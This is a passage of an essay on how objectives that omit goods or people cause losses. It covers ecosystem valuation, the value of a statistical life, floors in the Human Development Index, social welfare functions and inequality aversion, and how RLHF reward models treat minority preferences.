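In 1997, Costanza, d'Arge and colleagues tried to estimate the monetary value of all of nature in *The value of the world's ecosystem services and natural capital*. They used more than 100 studies of 17 services, from pollination to recreation, to estimate a yearly value per hectare for each type of ecosystem. Multiplying by the area of each type gave a total of $33 trillion a year, with a range of $16 trillion to $54 trillion. They compared this with a gross world product of $18 trillion, but later found that this was the 1987 figure and that the correct one was about $25 trillion.

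Costanza and colleagues wrote that their $33 trillion estimate of nature's value applies "at the current margin", and that its total value is infinite because human welfare would be zero without it. They also expected the demand for many services to rise without limit as their quantity approaches zero or some minimum level.

The economist Michael Toman objected to adding up a total at all in *Why not to calculate the value of the world's ecosystem services* (1998). One of the scientists behind a later paper in *Science* explained this kind of objection in *Times Higher Education*, saying that we can't live without the earth, so its value is either infinite or impossible to define. The scientist said economists should instead value the changes that particular policies would bring.

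In *The value of ecosystem services* (1998), a reply to critics, Costanza and colleagues answer that national accounts also multiply price by quantity. They value food this way even though the value of agriculture is infinite too, in the sense that there would be no economy without it. This is a fair defense of the comparison with world product, but it also means that neither number measures what people would lose if the services or goods being valued disappeared. In the example of ten goods, price times quantity gives each good a tenth of the total in every column of the table, whether removing it would mean losing 10% or everything.

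Such a total can even rise as people become worse off. If the water supply in the earlier example falls to 50 liters a day, the price on the curved line rises to 0.8 cents, and price times quantity doubles from 20 cents to 40. Sutton (2015), in *Can you put a dollar value on nature?*, reports an updated estimate of $145 trillion for 1997 and about $125 trillion for more recent years, and attributes the fall to damage to nature. If people find nature hard to replace, serious damage should raise such a total.

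The 1997 paper also cites crewed space missions and Biosphere 2, a sealed artificial ecosystem in Arizona, as signs that replacing nature's life support would be extremely complex and expensive. These projects are closer to a test of life without nature than any survey of what people would pay for a cleaner lake, though they test only whether people can stay alive.

### Small risks and certain death

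Governments use the *value of a statistical life* to decide how much to spend on safety. Suppose workers will accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 each. Ten thousand workers then receive $10 million in total, and on average one dies from the extra risk. Economists therefore put the value of a statistical life at $10 million, although none of the workers has agreed to die for that sum.

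The next table considers a person who has $1 million to spend over a lifetime, maximizes expected utility and gets no utility from money after death. It uses two utility functions, with m in millions of dollars and the utility of death set to zero. Both imply a value of a statistical life of $10 million.

| Chance of death | Small risk scaled up | Least they accept if utility is m^0.1 | Least they accept if utility is 1 − 1/(11m) |
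|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 | $1,001 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $106,000 | $112,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $500,000 | $670,000 | $1.1 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $1.9 million | no finite sum |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $1 billion | no finite sum |
| Certain | $10 million | no finite sum | no finite sum |

All three columns match for the tiny risks to which governments apply the figure, as when they consider making a road junction safer for the thousands of people who cross it. At a risk of one in two, the columns differ widely. This person has only $1 million, so they could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and they would not accept $10 million or any other sum in exchange for it.

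A thorough optimizer that ignores an attribute will almost certainly remove it. Estimating the harm by scaling up the compensation people accept for a slight loss of friendship or freedom would repeat the mistake in the second column.

### Where the zero comes from

The arguments so far rely on zero being a definite level. It is for thirst, but for many attributes someone has to choose where zero is, and that choice affects the trade-offs at every other level. The Human Development Index illustrates this effect. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) still uses the index to track progress, and reports that it rose by only 0.001 worldwide in 2025.

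The index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so a zero in any dimension now makes the whole index zero. UNDP gives quite different reasons for the minimum "goalposts" that define those zeros. It sets the floor for schooling at zero years because societies can subsist without formal education. That is a reason to think life without schools is worth something, yet the formula gives such a society a score of zero. The floor for income is $100 a head because people in very poor countries produce a good deal for themselves that official figures leave out, so people at the floor actually have more than $100.

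These floors fix how much income the index treats as equal to another year of life. If we hold the geometric mean constant, the value of one more year is

y · ln(y/y₀) / (L − L₀)

where y is income per head, L is life expectancy, and y₀ and L₀ are their floors. The table applies this to Benin, with the 2023 figures, and to an imaginary country with an income of $110 and a life expectancy of 60.

| Formula | Benin | Imaginary country |
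|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, income floor of $100 | $388 | $11 |
| Geometric mean, income floor of $100 | $339 | $0.26 |
| Geometric mean, income floor of $1 | $769 | $13 |

Moving the income floor from $100 to $1 more than doubles the value of a year of life in Benin, even though income there is far above both floors. In the imaginary country, the same change multiplies the value by fifty. With the floor at $100, people on $110 have almost none of something essential, so the formula gives extra income a very high value and extra years of life almost none.

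Real data produced a similar result. The economist Martin Ravallion calculated in the VoxEU article that the 2010 index valued a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents a head and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's score. The switch to the geometric mean lowered this value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion adds that the 2010 index values schooling at many times its economic return.

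Two other critics, William Easterly and Laura Freschi, complained that the new formula made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for UNDP that the method should be judged on whether it makes sense, regardless of who looks worse under it. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) responded by isolating the effect of the geometric mean, and found that it substantially lowered the scores of the least developed countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Rodríguez is right that the method should be judged this way, but a $100 income floor makes sense only if someone can explain why a country at that income has achieved nothing, however long its people live. Ravallion (2011) similarly argues that if UNDP thinks growth is the overwhelming issue for Zimbabwe, it should make that case openly.

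Ravallion proposed a different index with less extreme trade-offs. According to *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, the family of indices it belongs to does have more sensible trade-offs, but the index Ravallion had criticized ranks countries more sensibly. Trade-offs concern small changes within one country, while rankings compare countries that are far apart, so a formula can do well on one and badly on the other. This is the same identification problem, except that here people can observe the countries at both ends of the comparison.

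UNDP has also had to adjust zeros to make a formula work. Its inequality-adjusted index measures inequality in schooling by comparing the geometric mean of people's years of schooling with the arithmetic mean. A single adult who never went to school would make the geometric mean zero and measured inequality 100%, so UNDP adds one year to everyone's schooling for this step. For two people with zero and eight years, measured inequality is then 40%. Adding half a year would have made it 54%.

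### Evidence from severe deprivation

Some people have lived with very little of something important, and their experience reaches parts of the curve that ordinary choices don't.

Famine prices are the closest we have to a market estimate of value at low levels. In England in 1699, Charles Davenant published a table, usually credited to the statistician Gregory King, that shows the price of grain rising 30% when the harvest is a tenth below normal and 450% when it is half of normal. If the supply of everything else stayed the same, both figures imply a σ of about 0.4. Food would then be essential, with no sign that σ changes as the harvest falls to half. But nobody knows how King or Davenant arrived at the numbers, and half a harvest is still far from none. Famine prices also leave out the people who suffer most, because those with no money stop buying.

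Studies of hunger can also show whether food is a complement to other goods. In the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45, 36 healthy conscientious objectors volunteered to live on about half their usual food for roughly six months. Many lost interest in friends, studies and sex, and thought constantly about food. This suggests that other goods lose much of their value to a starving person. But the men had chosen to take part and knew when the experiment would end, so people in a real famine may react differently.

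Surveys after a famine have a worse problem because they leave out the people who died. If 300 of 1,000 people die and the survivors rate their lives at 4 out of 10 on average, counting the dead as zero lowers the average to 2.8. The survivors may also have been stronger or richer already. Famines usually bring disease, bereavement and displacement too, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the lack of food.

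Solitary confinement takes away most company but leaves food, shelter and some medical care, so it is closer to the omission of a single attribute. Researchers could ask prisoners what they would give up for an hour of conversation, or whether books, television and a larger cell make isolation tolerable. A prisoner who would accept none of these improvements in place of company would give us some evidence about σ when company is very scarce. But isolated prisoners are not a random sample. Many were violent or mentally ill beforehand, and some ask for isolation because they fear other prisoners. Hermits are unrepresentative too, since they choose solitude and presumably miss company less than most people do. Prisoners in isolation also lose freedom and control over their day, and most can look forward to release.

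Random assignment can remove the problem of selection, but it would be monstrous to assign people to isolation or starvation. A trial in Bucharest in the early 2000s instead randomly chose which of 136 young children in institutions would move to foster families. Those who moved later did better on intelligence tests, which is good evidence that early neglect does harm. But the institutions had deprived the children of attention, play and stable relationships all at once, and a test score does not measure how good a life is.

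People who adapt to a severe loss, as bereaved people partly do, may also give answers that reflect lower expectations, and the result can then depend on the question. Blattman (2009), in *the value of life in africa*, describes a study in which Deaton, Fortson and Tortora compared two kinds of survey question about well-being. The death of a close relative made little difference to where people placed their lives on a ladder from worst to best, but it had much larger effects on sadness and depression. Taken at face value, the ladder answers imply a low value of life and the reported feelings imply a much higher one. The economists could not say whether either was correct.

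More careful studies could reduce these problems, but nearly everyone they cover is short of other things too. Prisoners and famine victims do not have a hundred times the normal amount of everything else, as people might under a powerful optimizer. A few very rich recluses come closer, but they wanted to be alone, so they may value company less than most people do.

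## Leaving out people instead of attributes

An objective can cover everything that makes a life go well and still omit some of the people whose lives matter. A government might maximize the income of its supporters, or a company might train an AI system to please only its paying customers. The earlier formulas still apply, with each person's well-being as one attribute, but the elasticity of substitution (σ) now describes how an outside observer weighs one person's gain against another's loss. Unlike someone who gives up comfort for freedom, a person who loses so that a stranger can gain gets nothing in return.

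### Four social welfare functions

Suppose two people share ten units of a resource, and each person's welfare equals the amount they receive. The *utilitarian sum* adds their welfare together. The *Nash product*, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies it. *Maximin* looks only at the worst-off person. The economist Anthony Atkinson's function, from a 1970 paper on inequality, covers the range from the sum to maximin:

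W = (y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / (1 − ε)

Each y is one person's income, and ε is the observer's *inequality aversion*. At ε = 0, only total income matters. At ε = 1, logarithms replace the powers, and the function ranks outcomes in the same order as the Nash product of incomes. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

Atkinson also expressed the result in money. The *equally distributed equivalent* is the income that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it:

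((y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n)^(1/(1−ε))

| Rule | Five each | Nine and one | Ten and zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Nash product | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| Maximin | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017), in *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, consider one family with $45,000 and another with $5,000. Their average income is $25,000, but the equally distributed equivalent is $20,000 at ε = 0.5 and $9,000 at ε = 2. An observer with ε = 2 would therefore give up to 64% of total income to make the two families equal.

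*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* treats this measure as a general mean, which has the same formula as CES utility. Here the weights are all 1/n and ρ = 1 − ε. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), σ = 1/ε.

### When some people get nothing

Putting σ = 1/ε into the retained-share formula gives the loss when resources meant for n people go to only k of them. For ε below 1, the retained share is

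(k/n)^(ε/(1−ε))

| ε | σ | 9 of 10 people | 5 of 10 people | 1 of 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.002 | one billionth |
| 1 or more | 1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold at ε = 1 looks even stranger for people than for attributes, because there are so many people. If one person out of eight billion gets nothing, the loss is about a billionth of all resources at ε = 0.9 and all of them at ε = 1.

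But hardly anyone ends up with exactly nothing, and a small remainder can make a large difference, as it can with goods. In the next table, one person in ten keeps a tenth or a half of an equal share, and the other nine divide the rest.

| ε | Keeps 10% | Keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Maximin | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A floor at half of an equal share removes most of the loss under every rule except maximin. People can also work, trade, vote and resist to keep themselves above a floor, which an attribute like friendship can't do. These protections weaken if the optimizer no longer needs anyone's labor or consent.

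The comparison with today depends on whether the optimizer takes resources from the people it omits or merely fails to help them. Suppose one person in ten stays at today's income while everyone else becomes a hundred times richer. At ε = 2, the equally distributed equivalent is about nine times today's level, and it can't exceed ten times however rich the others become. Under maximin, the outcome is no better than today's.

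Very low incomes dominate the measure when ε is high. In the data that Gaspar and colleagues use, average household income per person in 2015 was $24,128 in the United States and $18,495 in Sweden. Raising ε from 1.5 to 2 lowers the American equivalent from $14,404 to $7,985, but the Swedish one only from $15,478 to $14,102, probably because more Americans in the survey reported almost no income. Survey income leaves out public health care, education and benefits in kind, so the formula probably overstates how poor some of these people were.

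### Diminishing returns without any concern for equality

Atkinson's ε combines how income affects each person's welfare with how an observer weighs welfare across people. An extra dollar may do less for a rich person's welfare than for a poor person's, and an observer may also think that an extra unit of *welfare* matters more when it goes to someone who has little of it. If welfare is the square root of income, a utilitarian who adds up welfare has an ε of 0.5. An observer who takes the square root of each person's welfare before adding has an ε of 0.75. With one person in ten omitted, the retained share is 0.90 for the first and 0.73 for the second.

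Diminishing returns to income can produce a huge loss on their own. Suppose that each person's welfare is y/(1 + y), which approaches 1 as their income y grows. Dividing 1,000 units of income equally among ten people gives total welfare of 9.9. If the optimizer omits one person, the total falls to 8.9, a loss of about a tenth. But only 83 units, divided equally among all ten, would also have produced 8.9. The retained share is therefore 0.08, because the other nine people gain almost nothing from the extra income.

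Both numbers are correct, but they measure different losses. The omission wastes 92% of the resources but destroys only a tenth of the welfare, and a utilitarian would care about the welfare. The British finance ministry's figure of 1.3 for diminishing returns would likewise put ε above 1 without special concern for the worse off. But this is true only if the ministry's formula holds down to zero income, where it makes welfare infinitely negative.

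### Harsanyi's argument for adding welfare together

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under a few plausible assumptions about risk, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the theorem to justify considering only such sums when an AI system's decisions affect many people.

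Two coin tosses show why the principles rule out complements. Each pair of numbers in the table gives Ann's welfare, then Bob's.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate luck | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Shared luck | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 or 0 in both gambles, so each is indifferent between them. Harsanyi's principles then require society to be indifferent too. The utilitarian sum satisfies this, with an expected value of 1 in both gambles. The Nash product violates the principles because its expected value is 0 for separate luck and 0.5 for shared luck.

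Egalitarians object that shared luck is better because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. They hold that inequality is bad in itself, even if no individual minds it. This implies that making the better-off worse off improves the world in one respect, though it benefits nobody. Critics call this awkward consequence leveling down.

The economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's axioms ignore whether a procedure is fair. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, society is indifferent about which of them gets it. The axioms then imply that society must also be indifferent between tossing a coin and simply choosing one of the patients, but many people think the coin is fairer.

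*Prioritarians*, named for a view Derek Parfit described, hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They don't care about comparisons between people as such, so they avoid leveling down. But they can override what everyone wants. Suppose Ann can have a welfare of 4 for certain or take an even chance of 0 or 9, and nobody else is affected. She prefers the gamble, which gives 4.5 on average. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare gives the certain outcome a score of 2 and the gamble an expected score of 1.5, so would stop her from gambling.

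Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the theorem is about welfare, because its utilities represent people's choices between gambles and need not be proportional to how well their lives go. The same gap appears in AI research. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses similar axioms to defend utilitarian aggregation in preference training, but acknowledges that its own utilities concern outcomes that are certain, not gambles.

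The theorem also does not guarantee that everyone counts, despite its association with utilitarianism. It assumes that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. This condition does not determine the weights, so a sum that gives some people a weight of zero still meets it. Ruling out zero weights requires a further principle, such as that society must prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

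If nobody's weight is zero, the dispute makes a moderate difference to the size of the loss. Reducing one person in ten to zero welfare is a loss of 10% under the plain sum and 19% for an observer who adds square roots, as in the earlier example of ten equal goods.

### How averse to inequality people are

In 1975, the economist Arthur Okun asked readers to imagine taking $4,000 from a family with $45,000 and giving it to four families with $5,000 each, using a leaky bucket that loses some of the money on the way. The largest leak a person would accept reveals their ε. For small transfers, this leak b satisfies

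(rich family's income / poor family's income)^ε = 1/(1 − b)

If one family is ten times as rich as another, an observer with ε = 0.2 accepts a leak of 37%, while an observer with ε = 2 accepts 99%. Okun's limit was 60%, which Gaspar and colleagues convert to an ε of 0.43. They report that several studies have found values of ε between 0.2 and 2.

Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo surveyed 3,000 adults in Finland, in a study described by Gaspar and colleagues, and found that estimates of ε depended heavily on the question. Four groups considered a transfer from the best-paid tenth of earners to the worst-paid tenth, with a different share of the money lost in each case. Fewer than 30% supported the transfer when half of the money would be lost, which suggests a median ε below 0.5. When the same respondents chose between income distributions, most picked the most equal one, which implies a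 median of 3 or more.

Researchers have also inferred ε from how countries redistribute through taxes and benefits. The last column below gives the retained share if one person in ten gets nothing.

| Evidence | ε | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Okun's own answer | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Finnish survey, leaky transfer | below 0.5 | above 0.90 |
| Finnish survey, choice of distribution | 3 or more | 0 |
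| Taxes in the US and most of southern Europe | below 1 | above 0 |
| Taxes in Belgium and Scandinavia | 1 to 3 | 0 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so they can't show whether the loss from omitting a tenth of the population would equal 8% of resources or all of them. The answers may not measure a trade-off very well either. In the Finnish survey, more than 20% of respondents still supported the transfer when 98.5% of the money would be lost in the process. Most of the support therefore remained, so respondents seem to have been applying a principle more than making a calculation. The questions also concern people with low incomes rather than people with nothing.

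Estimates of risk aversion are more common, but Gaspar and colleagues warn against using them for ε, even though the two formulas have the same form. Someone may take large risks with their own income and still refuse to let others go hungry.

### Whether people can be complements

Some complementarity between people is obvious. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, and parents suffer when their child suffers. But these effects already appear in each person's welfare, so the utilitarian sum includes them.

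A low σ between people implies that one person's deprivation can cancel the value of strangers' lives. Suppose one of ten people has a welfare of zero and nobody can help them. The Nash product is then zero whatever happens to the other nine, so it gives no reason to save those nine from the same fate. Maximin has the same defect, which its defenders fix by comparing the next-worst-off people when the worst-off are tied.

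That conclusion can make sense within a single life. If someone is permanently unconscious, more novelty doesn't benefit them. But nine healthy people still have everything that makes their lives good after a stranger dies. This seems a strong reason to treat people's welfare as additive, perhaps with extra weight for the worse off, even if the attributes within each life are complements.

Omitting a whole group is a harder case. If an objective omits everyone who speaks a certain language, the world may also lose that language's poetry and its speakers' ways of life. The total loss can then be larger than the sum of the losses to individual speakers, but the poetry and ways of life are attributes of the world that other people might value too.

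Fairness may explain most of the remaining intuition. A person can reasonably object to getting nothing, however much others gain. Like the refusals to trade in earlier surveys, this objection may reflect a rule about how to treat people rather than a judgment that the resulting world is worthless. If so, a limit on how much anyone may lose expresses it better than a low σ does.

### When people's values differ

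People can also lose out because the optimizer serves someone else's idea of a good future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith applies the argument that value is fragile to differences between humans. If extreme optimization of a slightly wrong utility function leads to a worthless future, and no two people have exactly the same values, then most people might be as dangerous to each other as a paperclip maximizer.

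Whose values an objective leaves out matters even in Yudkowsky's own examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine, which Yudkowsky considers ruinous. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday cases. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

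One hopeful reply is that people's values would converge if they thought long enough, which Carlsmith calls a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, and agreeing about the facts doesn't remove the conflict between them. Another reply is that selfish wants might saturate, leaving plenty for everything else, but then it might be possible to give AI systems values that saturate too.

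Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people should trust nobody but themselves, and not even their future selves, whose values might change after reading a book. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and expects that a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. Carlsmith concludes instead that people with different values live together partly because none of them can impose a vision on everyone else. The danger then comes from concentrated power as well as from wrong values. But a balance of power between several AI systems would not be enough if none of them cared about people.

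The value of a balance of power depends on how quickly returns to resources diminish. Suppose two groups want incompatible futures, and each scores a future 1 if it controls everything and 0 if it controls nothing. If the score is proportional to the group's share of resources, an even split gives each group 0.5, the same as the expected score from tossing a coin for total control. If the score is the square root of the share, an even split gives each group 0.71, while the coin toss still gives 0.5. Groups therefore have good reason to share if extra resources matter less to them as their share grows, but little to gain from sharing otherwise.

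### How preference training treats minorities

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and further training makes responses with a high predicted reward more likely. If people disagree, the reward model acts as a social welfare function, whether or not its designers chose one.

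*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced ones. By the standard formula in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a model that starts out giving both kinds equally often ends up giving 60% direct answers if the strength of optimization is 1, and 98% if it is 10. This narrowing is called *preference collapse*. As with the earlier optimizer that maximized 0.51x + 0.49y and put everything into x, a group can have 40% of the weight and still receive almost nothing.

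Pooling comparisons doesn't always favor the majority. In the ideal case, the reward model ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly chosen alternative, which is the *Borda rule* from voting theory. Suppose six people in ten rank three responses A, C, B from best to worst, and the other four rank them C, B, A. Response A wins 60% of its comparisons, but C wins 70%, so C comes first even though most people prefer A. If developers first replace the judgments on each pair with the majority's choice, as many do, A wins. This common cleaning step can discard a compromise that the raw data would have supported.

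Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early remedy in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They proved that a single reward model must misrepresent a group's preferences by at least a certain amount, and that this minimum grows as the group becomes more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. Their method groups annotators who make similar choices, learns a reward model for each group, and repeatedly trains the language model to help whichever group is currently worst off.

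As the ratio between two groups of simulated annotators went from 1:1 to 10:1, the accuracy of single reward models fell from 70% to 42% for the smaller group, which is worse than guessing, and rose from 67% to 72% for the larger group. With evenly split data, responses from the maximin model beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. With an ordinary reward model trained on an even split, the figures were 56% and 52%. Helping the worse-off group didn't hurt the other group here, but the models were small, and GPT-4 served as both the annotators and the judge.

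A group can also lose out without being outnumbered. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. A pooled reward model agreed with the best-served group 56% of the time and with the worst-served group 40% of the time. Each group had 20 raters, so the gap must have a cause other than the one they give, a majority dominating minorities. Using a separate reward model for each group raised agreement to between 64% and 73%.

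Maximizing average welfare is less demanding than protecting the worst-off group, but ordinary preference data may not support even that. A comparison shows which response someone prefers, but not how strongly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves in the worst case. Suppose people choose their favorite response over their least favorite about 99.3% of the time, and each person makes only one comparison. Then no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. A method that works directly with the pairwise comparisons reaches this limit, while standard RLHF can do much worse.

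More egalitarian aims need more information. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per person, a population of indifferent people can look the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each is. Developers could then optimize whichever social welfare function they chose.

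Much of this conflict is avoidable because giving one user a concise answer doesn't stop another from getting a detailed one. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the example of two equally common types of user, each of which values a different one of two responses and gets nothing from the other. Any policy that ignores type achieves an average welfare of 0.5, but giving each type its favorite achieves 1. The paper's method learns a policy that takes into account which groups a user belongs to, and these groups can overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the welfare that the best single policy for that group would give, compared with 78% under a method that ignored groups.

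Personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that developers had not yet applied methods for plural values to widely available models.

Serving each group separately also fails when one decision affects everyone, such as a hospital's choice of who gets a kidney. For such cases, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize the utilitarian sum while limiting the harm to any person or group, with maximin as a special case. The limit works like the floor in the earlier table. Designers can still add up people's welfare, but a higher total can't justify leaving someone with nothing.
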